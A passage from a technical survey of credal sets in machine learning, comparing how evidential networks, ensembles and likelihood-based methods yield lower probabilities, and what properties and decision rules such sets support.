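*Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) proves that these opinions and Dirichlet distributions correspond one to one, so the translation loses no information. In the example, dividing the number of classes by the uncertainty recovers the strength, 3/0.375 = 8, and multiplying each belief by 8 recovers the evidence. Dirichlet models therefore do have a systematic translation, contrary to what Wang, Wang and colleagues argued.

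It does change what the numbers mean. The Dirichlet distribution with parameters (5, 2, 1) assigns a 23% chance to probability vectors in which a has probability below 0.5, but the credal set contains none of these vectors.

The mass function also assigns mass only to single classes and the whole set, so the lower probability of "a or b" is always the sum of the lower probabilities of a and b, unless these are the only classes. Suppose an ensemble has two members, one assigning probability 1 to a and the other assigning probability 1 to b. Its lower probability is 1 for "a or b" and 0 for each class alone. If there is a third class c, no evidence vector can represent this state, in which c is impossible but the choice between a and b is completely open.

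### The imprecise Dirichlet model

The much older imprecise Dirichlet model, from Peter Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), gives the same interval. It estimates the unknown proportions of categories in a population from a sample. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs one Dirichlet prior, which acts like a set of imaginary observations. Walley fixes their total number, called the strength, and considers every way of dividing them among the categories.

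Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, set out the resulting bounds. For nₖ observations of class k out of N, and strength s, the probability of k lies between

nₖ / (N + s) and (nₖ + s) / (N + s).

With counts (4, 1, 0) and strength 3, the bounds on a are 4/8 = 0.5 and 7/8 = 0.875, the same as before.

The match is exact for any evidence when the strength equals the number of classes, K. In subjective logic, the base rate tₖ is the share of the uncertainty u that class k receives, and *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) writes the resulting probability as bₖ + u·tₖ. Substituting for bₖ and u gives (eₖ + K·tₖ)/(N + K), where N is now the total evidence. This is the average prediction under a prior with K imaginary observations divided according to t. Evidential networks set every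 base rate to 1/K, which gives the usual average. Allowing all possible base rates gives every distribution in the core of the belief function.

Here the imprecise Dirichlet model gives the same set as ε-contamination, which mixes a fixed distribution with a share ε of any other distribution. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (Rocchi, Stella and de Campos, 2025) presents both models. The set consists of every mixture of 62.5% of the observed proportions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and 37.5% of any distribution.

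Strength 1 narrows the interval for a to [4/6, 5/6], or about [0.67, 0.83]. There is a good argument for a strength that doesn't depend on the number of classes. If class c is split into two subclasses, neither with any evidence, the subjective-logic rule raises the strength to 4 and widens the interval for a from [0.5, 0.875] to [0.44, 0.89]. With 100 classes and the same evidence, the interval would be [0.04, 0.99]. At strength 1 it stays at [0.67, 0.83] however finely the other classes are divided.

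Applying strength 1 to an existing network creates a different problem. The network's own average probability for a is 0.625, which lies outside [0.67, 0.83], because the network was trained with one imaginary observation per class added to its evidence. To use strength 1 consistently, one would have to train the network with parameters eₖ + 1/K, and the same evidence would then give an average of 0.72 for a.

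### Combining several evidential networks

Caprio and colleagues keep the prior fixed and vary the evidence instead. They train several evidential networks and form the convex hull of the networks' average predictions. Suppose a second network gives evidence (7, 0, 0) and a third gives (2, 1, 0). The three averages are (0.625, 0.25, 0.125), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.333, 0.167), so the lower and upper probabilities of a are 0.5 and 0.8. The rest of the method is the same as for an ordinary ensemble.

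Their networks are Posterior Networks, which compute evidence differently from the networks of Sensoy and colleagues. A Posterior Network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and fits a density to the training images of each class in that compressed space. The evidence for a class is the number of its training images multiplied by the density at the new image. An image far from all the training data should therefore get little evidence for any class.

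A 2026 revision of the paper tests the method on MNIST with three networks that have different activation functions. It measures how well epistemic uncertainty identifies mistakes by the probability that a randomly chosen misclassified image has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correctly classified one. This probability was 0.947 when the score was the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set of the three networks, 0.926 when it was the mutual information computed from one network's Dirichlet distribution, and 0.961 when it was the mutual information between the three networks' average predictions. These results suggest that the improvement over a single network came from using three networks and not from the credal set.

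After the researchers added random noise to the pixels, the method's accuracy fell to 47.92%, compared with 90.30% for a comparable set of Bayesian networks. The method's epistemic uncertainty still separated noisy images from clean ones well, with a score of 0.934 on the same scale.

Caprio and colleagues also construct a credal set from a single network's average prediction p. They let each class's weight vary between pₖ and (1 + d)·pₖ, then rescale the weights to sum to one. With d = 1, the interval for a in the example is 0.45 to 0.77. They choose d by comparing the single network with a reference set from several networks on separate images.

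Choosing d from the Dirichlet distribution itself works badly. Caprio and colleagues consider parameters (n, n, 1) and take the smallest such set that contains 90% of the distribution. As n grows, the distribution concentrates at (0.5, 0.5, 0), but the set doesn't shrink to that point, because the probability of the third class is tiny but still varies by large factors. A value of d large enough to cover that variation also lets the probabilities of the first two classes vary widely.

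### Why the widths differ

The table compares the sets for evidence (4, 1, 0). The sampled bounds are typical values for 100 draws, and the last row uses the two additional networks from the example above.

| Construction | Class a | Class b | Class c | Non-specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of 100 draws | 0.22 to 0.94 | 0.02 to 0.67 | 0 to 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Belief function, or strength 3 | 0.5 to 0.875 | 0.125 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.375 | 0.41 |
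| Strength 1 | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.17 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Averages of three networks | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.33 | 0.1 to 0.17 | 0.21 |

The envelope of draws shows how far individual probability vectors spread under one network's distribution. The belief function shows how far the average prediction could move if the prior's imaginary observations were divided differently among the classes. Its set is narrower than the envelope because an average varies much less than a single draw. The hull of several networks shows how much separately trained networks disagree about the average prediction.

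The sets also respond differently to more evidence. If the evidence rises tenfold to (40, 10, 0), the belief function's interval for a shrinks from a width of 0.375 to 0.057, roughly in inverse proportion to the strength. The sampled interval shrinks only from about 0.72 to 0.28, because the spread of a Dirichlet distribution falls as the inverse square root of its strength. The hull need not shrink, since the three networks' predictions can differ however much evidence each network produces.

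The order reverses when there is no evidence, that is, when all three networks output (0, 0, 0). The belief function is then vacuous, and the sampled set covers most of the triangle. The hull is the single point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), because every network has that average. The procedure of Caprio and colleagues would still give no answer, since the entropy is at its maximum, but its rule for naming the main source of uncertainty would attribute the uncertainty to randomness in the outcome. This is a serious weakness for unfamiliar inputs, where an evidential network should output low evidence.

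### Does the evidence measure knowledge?

All widths that depend on Dirichlet strength rely on the assumption that more evidence means more knowledge. Two papers from 2024 dispute this. One of them, *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen et al., 2024), builds on earlier findings that the learned epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite data. It analyses a wide class of evidential loss functions together and concludes that when these methods work in practice, they do so despite poor uncertainty quantification.

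Suppose a fair coin toss decides an input's label, and the network can output any amount of evidence for heads and for tails. With the penalty at full weight, the loss of Sensoy and colleagues is lowest when the evidence is about 0.12 for each side. The uncertainty u is then 2/2.24, or 0.89, and the belief function puts the probability of heads between 0.05 and 0.95. This interval stays the same however many tosses are observed. By contrast, the imprecise Dirichlet model at strength 2 puts the probability of heads between 0.499 and 0.501 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses.

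The high uncertainty in this case comes from the randomness of the label, which is aleatoric. If the label is always heads, the loss keeps falling as the evidence for heads grows, so u tends to zero. Removing the penalty doesn't fix the problem, because the variance term then favors ever larger evidence in the right proportions, even if the network has seen only a few tosses. The high uncertainty also isn't specific to the squared-error loss. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), an evaluation of uncertainty estimates in two-class problems, trains its evidential network with a logarithmic loss. At the same penalty weight, that loss gives evidence of about 0.33 for each side of the coin and an uncertainty of 0.75.

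*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) identifies difficulties in optimising such losses and argues that the resulting epistemic uncertainty is relative, not absolute. On this view the scores may still rank inputs sensibly, which is enough for choosing the images a person should check, but not for a lower probability, which depends on the absolute amount of evidence. Multiplying all of a network's evidence by ten would leave the ranking by u unchanged but move the interval for a from [0.5, 0.875] to [0.75, 0.81]. Any comparison of set sizes between evidential networks and other models therefore depends on this arbitrary scale.

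The strongest argument for evidential networks is that they can recognise unfamiliar inputs in a single run. Sensoy and colleagues reported that they were much better at this than Bayesian neural networks. Shen and Wornell accept that evidential methods can be effective, but interpret them as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, not as measures of what a model knows. They suggest adding uncertainty about the model itself, which takes more computation. The construction from several networks is one way to do this.

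That construction also avoids the problem with the coin. After enough tosses, each network's average would be close to (0.5, 0.5), so the hull would shrink almost to a point, whatever the strengths. Posterior Networks tie evidence more closely to the amount of data by multiplying a fitted density by the number of training images, but that density has no fixed upper limit. Caprio and colleagues caution that treating Dirichlet concentration as a calibrated measure of uncertainty needs separate statistical justification.

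For a trained evidential network, the belief function is the better default. It is exact and repeatable, and it becomes vacuous when there is no evidence. Sampling adds noise without making the evidence more trustworthy. If several networks are available, the hull of their averages depends less on an arbitrary scale, but it should be reported with the networks' strengths so that a shared lack of evidence remains visible.

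## How the number and choice of samples set the size of the credal set

Each lower bound is a minimum over the members, so adding a member can never raise it, and the credal set can only grow or stay the same. The size of a credal set therefore depends partly on how many predictions are drawn, whereas the average prediction and the mutual information settle towards fixed values as members are added.

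### How fast the set grows

Suppose there are two classes, and the probability of the first is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, as it is for an evidential network with no evidence. Then n draws cut the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, each with an average length of 1/(n + 1). The interval from the lowest draw to the highest covers every gap except the two at the ends, so its expected width is

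(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The width is 0.875 for 15 draws and 0.98 for 100. Most models are more certain than this, so the table also gives the expected width for draws from a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Draws | Width, uniform draws | Width, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.116 |
| 15 | 0.875 | 0.174 |
| 30 | 0.935 | 0.204 |
| 50 | 0.961 | 0.225 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 0.251 |
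| 500 | 0.996 | 0.304 |

With the bell curve, 100 draws give an interval 44% wider than 15 draws do, although both samples come from the same distribution.

After n draws, the next draw widens the interval with probability 2/(n + 1) for any continuous distribution, because it is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1. This probability is one in eight for the sixteenth draw and about one in fifty for the 101st. With more classes, there are more event bounds that a new draw can lower. With ten classes, the sixteenth draw lowers about 64 of the 1,022 bounds on average.

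### The limit is total ignorance

If a model's distribution over probability vectors has full support, meaning that it gives every region of the simplex some probability, the credal set approaches the vacuous set as the number of samples grows. For any event A other than the full set of classes, and any small ε > 0, some region of the simplex gives A a probability below ε. If a draw lands in that region with probability q, n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. The lower probability of A therefore eventually falls below ε.

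Every Dirichlet distribution has full support, and so does the prediction of a Bayesian network with a Gaussian posterior over the weights and biases of its last layer. The credal set therefore grows toward the whole probability simplex as more samples are drawn. More evidence slows this growth but doesn't change its limit. For a two-class Dirichlet distribution with evidence of 4 for each class, about 780 draws give an even chance that the lower bound on the first class is below 0.1. With evidence of 49 for each class, the same chance takes more than 10²³ draws. The limit is irrelevant in practice for a concentrated distribution, but the credal set of a diffuse one approaches it with an ordinary number of samples.

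An ensemble has no explicit distribution to sample from. Its set grows towards the range of predictions the training procedure can produce, which may be much smaller than the simplex.

### Unequal counts in the 2025 comparison

Manchingal and colleagues used 100 predictions for the Bayesian and evidential networks but only 15 for the ensemble. For an interval network, they used ten samples for each bound. The sizes of the resulting credal sets are therefore not directly comparable.

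In their own test, they varied the number of Bayesian samples from 50 to 500 and ensemble members from 5 to 30, and recomputed their score, which adds the set's distance from the true class to its non-specificity. The score got worse as the numbers rose, because the sets grew without getting correspondingly closer to the true class. The effect was stronger for the ensemble, as expected from the table above. Going from 5 to 30 draws widens the bell-curve interval by 76%, compared with 35% for going from 50 to 500.

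With equal weight on distance and non-specificity, the Bayesian network scored 0.409 on CIFAR-10 and the ensemble 0.415. A gap this small could easily reverse with a different number of members. Scoring random subsets of 15 Bayesian samples and averaging the results would allow a comparison at equal sample size without retraining either model.

Even very low evidence cannot alone explain the evidential network's non-specificity of 2.267 on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, a network with no evidence at all would still be far from the vacuous limit after 100 draws. The highest probability that any draw gives a particular class would average only about 0.43, so the upper probabilities of the ten classes would sum to about 4.3. This sum equals the average set size under the mass function. Non-specificity is the average logarithm of set size, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, which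 here is 1.46.

The reported value must therefore come from a later step, either the fixed budget of events or the replacement of negative masses. The budget is a plausible cause. If the calculation kept only the bounds on single classes and gave the remaining mass to the full set, 100 draws from the same distribution would give a non-specificity of 2.28.

### Trimming must drop whole members

Replacing the minimum with a less extreme value, such as the median or the tenth percentile, can destroy coherence if it is done separately for each event. Suppose three members predict (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). Each class gets 0.5 from two members and 0 from the third, so its median is 0.5. The three lower bounds sum to 1.5, so anyone who bets at those rates is certain to lose.

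Milder trimming can fail in the same way. Suppose there are ten classes and ten members, and each member gives probability zero to a different class and 1/9 to every other class. Dropping the lowest value for each class removes only a tenth of the values, but every class then has a lower bound of 1/9. These bounds sum to 10/9, which again guarantees a loss. Trimming drops a different member for each class, so there may be no distribution that satisfies all the remaining bounds.

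Dropping whole members avoids this problem because the remaining members form a non-empty set of distributions, so their lower envelope is coherent by the lower envelope theorem. *Credal ensembling in multi-class classification* (Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke, 2025) ranks the members by their distance from a representative prediction, such as the average. It then discards a chosen share of the members, furthest first, and takes the convex hull of the rest.

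Dropping a fixed share of the members also removes the dependence on sample size, except for random variation. If the members' probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1, keeping the 80% nearest the average leaves an interval that approaches 0.1 to 0.9 as more members are added. Dropping a fixed number of members would only delay the interval's growth.

But trimming discards the members that disagree most, and disagreement is often the useful signal. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* tests this with 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. It measures the probability that a picture of a house number, a kind of image not in the training data, gets a higher epistemic uncertainty than a CIFAR-10 photograph. This probability was 0.955 without trimming, 0.950 after dropping 20% of the members and 0.921 after dropping 90%. Dropping 95% left a single network, and the probability fell to 0.5,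 which is chance.

### A threshold on likelihood

Another approach is to decide which models are plausible before looking at their predictions. The likelihood of a model is the product of the probabilities it gives to the training labels. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* defines a model's relative likelihood as its likelihood divided by that of the best model. The credal set consists of the predictions of all models whose relative likelihood is at least a threshold α. More samples then approximate this fixed set better instead of widening the bounds indefinitely.

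For example, if a coin shows six heads in ten tosses, the best estimate of the probability of heads is 0.6. The value 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so α = 0.9 excludes it and α = 0.8 includes it. The interval for heads is 0.53 to 0.67 at α = 0.9, and about 0.49 to 0.70 at α = 0.8. The interval narrows with more data, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, it is 0.593 to 0.607 at α = 0.9.

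For neural networks the method can only approximate this set. It trains one network fully and stops the others early, at relative likelihoods spaced evenly between α and 1. To keep the networks diverse, it adds 100 to one class's bias in the last layer of each network before training, cycling through the classes. The networks then start at the corners of the simplex and move inwards, so the set begins vacuous and shrinks with training. With the usual starting weights, all networks begin near the centre and the set grows from almost nothing. On a language task with three classes, the results stopped changing noticeably at about 20 networks.

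The experiments probably applied the threshold to the average likelihood per image rather than to the full likelihood. If they had used the full likelihood over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a threshold of α = 0.2 would have let the average log-likelihood per image fall by only about 0.00003, and the weakest network would have been almost as accurate as the best one. But at α = 0.2 the weakest network had an accuracy of 49%, against about 94% for the fully trained one. If the threshold did apply to the average, the set does not narrow with more data. For the coin at α = 0.9, the interval would be 0.37 to 0.80 after ten tosses and the same after a thousand with the same share of heads.

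### Coverage and width

One can judge whether credal sets have a sensible size by their coverage, which is the share of test inputs whose credal set contains the true distribution over classes. The vacuous set, which contains every distribution, always has a coverage of 1, so coverage means little without a measure of size. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* measures size by efficiency, which is one minus the average width of the classes' probability intervals.

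The true distribution is usually unknown, so the experiments use human annotators' votes instead. CIFAR-10H has about 51 votes for each CIFAR-10 test image. ChaosNLI has 100 votes for each pair of sentences on whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All the methods in the table used 20 networks. The width is one minus the reported efficiency.

| Method | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 width | ChaosNLI coverage | ChaosNLI width |
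|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 0.754 | 0.234 | 0.851 | 0.688 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.8 | 0.581 | 0.106 | 0.410 | 0.369 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 1 | 0.498 | 0.050 | 0.246 | 0.243 |
| Ordinary ensemble, intervals | 0.450 | 0.037 | 0.453 | 0.393 |
| Ordinary ensemble, convex hull | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.298 | 0.393 |
| Hull after dropping 20% of members | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.165 | 0.231 |

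An ordinary ensemble of 20 networks missed the annotators' distribution more than half the time on both datasets, even with the wider interval set. Because ChaosNLI has three classes, its interval set is the same as the core. The table therefore also shows what the lower probability adds to the hull: the core covered 45% of the distributions and the hull 30%, with the same average width.

The hull's coverage of zero on CIFAR-10 is mostly due to the test. When all annotators choose the same class, the other nine classes have a probability of exactly zero. A network with a softmax output never gives exactly zero, and neither does any average of such networks, so the hull cannot contain this distribution. The interval set cannot strictly contain it either, and its coverage of 0.450 presumably depends on a small tolerance in the check. The share of 51 votes that a class receives is also only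 an estimate of its probability. If the true probability is 0.5, the share typically differs from it by about 0.07, which is larger than most of the average widths for CIFAR-10 in the table.

The threshold α lets the user directly control the balance between coverage and width, which ordinary ensembles do not. In theory, α = 1 should leave only the best model's prediction, but the average width at that setting is still 0.050 because the method trains 20 separate networks to the end. The number of networks therefore matters again there.

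The best threshold also depends on the task. On the test with house numbers, the detection score was 0.948 at α = 1 and 0.582 at α = 0.2, although coverage was much better at α = 0.2. Poorly trained networks disagree about familiar images as well as unfamiliar ones, so their sets are wide for both.

### One network instead of many

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* keeps the likelihood threshold but needs only one trained network and no samples. For each class, the method adds a constant t to the network's score for that class on every training example before applying the softmax, which makes the predictions worse. It finds the lowest and highest t for which the relative likelihood is at least α, then applies these two shifts to a new input to get the lower and upper probability of that class.

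If p is the network's probability for the class, the shifted probability is

p·eᵗ / (p·eᵗ + 1 − p).

Suppose the network predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the allowed shifts run from −0.5 to 0.5 for every class. The intervals are then 0.59 to 0.79, 0.13 to 0.29 and 0.06 to 0.15. A higher α always gives a smaller set, contained in the set for any lower α, so the size depends on the threshold and not on a number of draws. The set contains the original prediction, so the bounds avoid sure loss. They may not be coherent, because one class can have a wide range of shifts while the others have very narrow ones, but natural extension makes them coherent.

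The formula also shows the method's main weakness. The allowed shifts come from the training data and are the same for every input, so the interval for a class depends only on p. A familiar image and an unfamiliar one with the same predicted probabilities therefore get the same credal set, and a confident mistake on an unfamiliar image gets a narrow interval. Similarly, a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known get the same set if the model predicts 50/50 for both.

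Despite this, the method did well on coverage and width. On CIFAR-10 it combined them better than the relative-likelihood ensemble at high coverage and about as well at medium coverage. On ChaosNLI it matched that ensemble at high coverage and the trimmed ensemble at low coverage. It was slightly worse than the ensembles at recognising unfamiliar images. Its strongest advantage is that it adds no training and works on large pretrained models that few users could afford to train even once.

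Shifting one class's score at a time is a simplification. When all the scores can shift at once, the highest probability is easy to find by optimisation, but a search for the lowest can stop at a local minimum that isn't the lowest. The exact intervals would be at least as wide, because simultaneous shifts include every single-class shift.

### Members that make different assumptions

Wang and colleagues change the source of disagreement among ensemble members by training each network on a different share of every batch, always the examples on which its loss is highest. With five networks, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. The last network trains in the ordinary way, while the 50% share prepares the first for test data that consists mostly of hard cases. The credal set is the interval set of the networks' predictions.

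To check that the choice of hard examples matters, they also trained networks on random shares of each batch. With 10% of the training labels deliberately wrong, training on hard examples gave a score of 0.922 at detecting house numbers, compared with 0.887 for training on random shares.

With this method, going from 5 to 20 networks raised the detection score from 0.966 to 0.974 for house numbers and from 0.914 to 0.925 for photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 other classes. The interval set also scored higher than the smaller convex hull at every ensemble size. Wang and colleagues explain that the extra size raises uncertainty more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. A larger set can therefore be an advantage when only the ranking of inputs matters, even though it counts against a model in a score that penalizes size.

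The method has no reliable way to control the size of the set. Raising the lowest share from 50% to 90% left the scores for CIFAR-100 between 0.912 and 0.914. Wang and colleagues present this as robustness, but it also means the setting can't be used to reach a desired coverage. Their comparisons measure detection and accuracy, not whether the sets contain the true distribution.

### What a valid set would guarantee

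Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, call a credal set valid if it contains the true distribution over classes for the input. If the set is valid, the true probability of any group of classes is at least its lower probability. In their example, class A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, class B between 0.3 and 0.4, and class C between 0 and 0.1. The lower probability of "A or B" is 0.9, so a user who reports these two classes will be right at least 90% of the time on inputs of this kind.

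Often no event has exactly the required lower probability, so the method may include a class at random. It chooses an inclusion probability b(k) for each class k to minimize the sum of these probabilities, while keeping the sum of b(k)·p(k) at or above the required level for every corner p of the credal set. In Walley's theory, b is a gamble whose lower expectation must reach that level.

Suppose three ensemble members give classes a, b and c the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and a prediction set must have probability at least 0.8 under every member. The set {a, b} falls short because its probability under the third member is only 0.7. Always including a and b, and including c a third of the time, raises this to 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8. The average set size is then 2.33 classes, the smallest that meets the 0.8 level.

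Each distribution added to the credal set adds a condition, which can enlarge the prediction set but never shrink it. At the vacuous limit, where the credal set contains every distribution, ten classes and a level of 0.9 require each class to be included with probability 0.9, so the prediction set contains nine classes on average. An oversized credal set therefore does not reduce coverage, but it can make the prediction set too large to be of much use.

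Javanmardi and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic to assume valid sets, and the coverage figures above support this. When validity is unknown, they use conformal risk control to adjust the required level on separate calibration examples whose distributions over classes are known. This method picks the least cautious setting whose average error on the calibration examples, plus a small correction for their number, stays within a chosen limit. This guarantees that, with high probability over the data, the reported classes contain the true one at least as often as required.

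The same calibration examples could be used to choose how many members to include or trim, by measuring how often each candidate set contains the true distribution. However, most datasets have only one label per example and so do not provide the true distributions.

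## Which properties the translation should preserve

Manchingal and colleagues' main theoretical argument for their translation is that it produces a coherent lower probability. They add that a credal set hedges against misspecification, the case where none of the distributions under consideration generated the data.

By the lower envelope theorem, the lower envelope of any non-empty set of probability vectors is coherent, however inaccurate the vectors are. Suppose a photograph shows a fox, and three networks predict (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) and (0.97, 0.01, 0.02) for cat, dog and fox. Their envelope is coherent, but it gives cat a lower probability of 0.96, so an agent who buys a ticket on cat at that price loses 0.96. The set doesn't hedge against the error either, because every distribution in the core gives fox a probability of at most 0.02. A rule that ignored the networks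 and always returned the vacuous lower probability would also be coherent.

A translation therefore has to meet further conditions. Bradley's candidate norms for rational degrees of belief are that they should be coherent, allow learning from evidence, and not depend on irrelevant details of how the problem is presented. Research on opinion pooling, which combines several people's probabilities into one group opinion, gives more specific lists. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) surveys these conditions, and *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* (Stewart and Ojea Quintana) extends them to groups whose joint opinion is a set of distributions. The members of an ensemble can take the place of the people in the group.

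The tests below compare the convex hull, the core of the lower envelope, the interval set and the clipped belief function, which comes from setting negative masses to zero and rescaling the rest.

### Keeping the members inside

If all members predict the same vector, the translation should return only that vector. All four translations do. The lower bounds on the single classes then sum to one, so no other distribution satisfies them, and all the mass lies on single classes, so there is nothing to clip.

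Every member's prediction should also lie in the credal set. The hull, the core and the interval set contain the members by construction, but the clipped belief function may not. In the earlier example with four classes, all three members gave class d a probability of 0.4, and clipping changed it to exactly 0.308. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a condition called No Regrets, which requires that the bets a group makes at its pooled prices have no expected loss under any member's prediction. An agent using the clipped set would violate this condition by selling tickets on d for 0.308, since each ticket has an expected value of 0.4 under every member's prediction.

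Adding a member should never remove a distribution from the set. The hull, the core and the interval set can only grow when a member joins, but the clipped belief function's set can lose distributions. The first two members of the same example, (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0.4) and (0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.4), have an envelope with masses of 0.3 on a, 0.3 on "b or c" and 0.4 on d, so clipping changes nothing and d stays at 0.4. Adding the third member, (0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4), creates a negative mass, and clipping then puts d at 0.308. The new set has no distribution in common with the old one, although all three members give d a probability of 0.4.

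Mutual information behaves differently because it is an average over the members. For two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it is 0.53 bits. A third member that predicts (0.5, 0.5) lowers it to 0.35 bits but leaves the credal set unchanged.

### Merging classes

The list of classes is partly a matter of convention. One dataset may have a single class for dogs while another has a class for each breed, and a user may only want to know whether an animal is a pet. Merging classes means adding their probabilities. The result should be the same whether the user merges classes before or after the translation.

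In the ensemble with two members and four animals, two of the four translations give different results depending on whether the user merges classes before or after translating. One member splits its probability equally between cat and wolf, and the other splits it equally between dog and fox, so both give "cat or dog" a probability of 0.5. If the user first merges the classes into pets and wild animals, both members predict (0.5, 0.5), and all four translations return that point. If the user translates first, the hull and the core still give "cat or dog" a probability of 0.5, but the interval set allows any probability from 0 to 1. The clipped belief function puts mass 1/6 on each of four pairs of classes and 1/3 on the full set, so it allows any probability from 1/6 to 5/6.

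Stewart and Ojea Quintana call this the marginalisation property and prove that a pooling rule has it exactly when the probabilities it allows for an event depend only on the event and on the members' probabilities for that event. The core meets this condition because an event's range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gives it. The intervals don't meet it, because they build the range for "cat or dog" from separate bounds on the individual animals.

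This result gives each event the same bounds whether the user merges classes before or after translating, but the core as a whole can still depend on the order. Suppose the user merges dog and fox instead. The members then predict (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) for cat, "dog or fox" and wolf. In the original four-class core, cat and wolf always have equal probabilities, and merging afterwards keeps them equal. Translating the merged predictions gives a larger core that contains (0.5, 0.5, 0), because the bounds only limit cat and wolf to at most 0.5 each. The hull gives the same set in both orders.

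Some critics dispute that a pooling rule should have this property. In Kyburg and Pittarelli's *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (1992), a man asks two professors he doesn't know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers to the second question may show that he should ignore one professor completely. If he merges first and keeps only the probabilities for the two states, he loses this clue. An ensemble could lose a similar clue if a network with a failed training run gives a high probability to an absurd class. The objection is a good reason to look for faulty members before merging, but it doesn't favour intervals over the core, since neither uses the clue.

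### Comparisons that every member shares

The members of the three-class example predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so each gives a a probability at least 0.1 higher than b. But the core also contains (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), where a and b are tied.

A bet costs 0.05, pays 1 if the class is a, loses 1 if it is b, and pays nothing if it is c. Before the cost, its expected payoffs under the three members are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so its expected profit is at least 0.05 everywhere in the hull, and an agent who uses the hull accepts it. The core contains the tied distribution, under which the expected profit is −0.05, so an agent who uses the core refuses a bet that is favourable under every network's prediction. An agent who uses the interval set or the clipped belief function also refuses it, since both coincide with the core in this example.

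An agent can also calculate the core's answer directly from the event bounds, using a Choquet integral. The worst payoff is −1. The payoff is at least one unit higher if the class is not b, an event whose lower probability is 0.6, and another unit higher if the class is a, whose lower probability is 0.4. The total is −1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 0 before the cost.

Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) state in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* that the Choquet integral never exceeds the lowest expected payoff in the credal set, and equals it if the lower probability is 2-monotone. The envelope here is 2-monotone, but the integral is 0 and the lowest expected payoff among the members is 0.1. The equality therefore holds for the full core but can fail for other sets with the same envelope, such as the collections of predictors that, as Chau et al. note, researchers typically use to construct lower probabilities.

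Another argument against the additional distributions in the core concerns accuracy. Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem that if a probability function is not a weighted average of the group's opinions, there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. For the tied distribution (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), one such alternative is (0.45, 0.35, 0.2), the midpoint between the second and third members. Under the Brier score, which measures squared error, the inaccuracy a member expects from a prediction increases with the squared distance between the prediction and the member's own probabilities. The squared distances from the three members are 0.14, 0.02 and 0.02 for the tied distribution, and 0.095, 0.015 and 0.015 for the midpoint.

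This argument judges accuracy by the members' own predictions, so it loses its force if all the members are wrong in the same direction. On the ChaosNLI sentence pairs, the core of an ordinary ensemble contained the annotators' distribution more often than the hull did. Some of the distributions that are inferior according to every member's prediction were therefore correct. Elkin and Pettigrew also caution that nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory measure of accuracy for sets of distributions.

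### Choosing with a credal set

Whether a lost comparison matters depends on how the user makes decisions from a credal set. With a single distribution, the usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected payoff, and several rules extend this to credal sets.

Suppose an ensemble's two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Under their convex hull, class 1 can have any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and passing the image to a person is worth 0.45 after costs.

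Levi's E-admissibility rule keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Naming class 1 and naming class 2 both qualify, but passing the image on doesn't, because under every distribution one of the classes has a probability of at least 0.5.

Walley's maximality rule discards an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected payoff under every distribution. It keeps the option of passing the image on, which is better than naming class 1 if class 1 has probability 0.1, and better than naming class 2 if class 1 has probability 0.9. All three options therefore remain.

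Maximin compares the options by their lowest expected payoffs. These are 0.1 for naming either class and 0.45 for passing the image on, so the maximin choice is to pass it on.

Both E-admissibility and maximality reduce to the usual rule when the set contains a single distribution, as *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) notes. All four translations map a single vector to itself, so an ordinary network's decisions stay the same. For larger sets, every E-admissible option is also maximal. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) therefore saves computation by finding the maximal options first, then solving one linear program per option to check whether that option is E-admissible.

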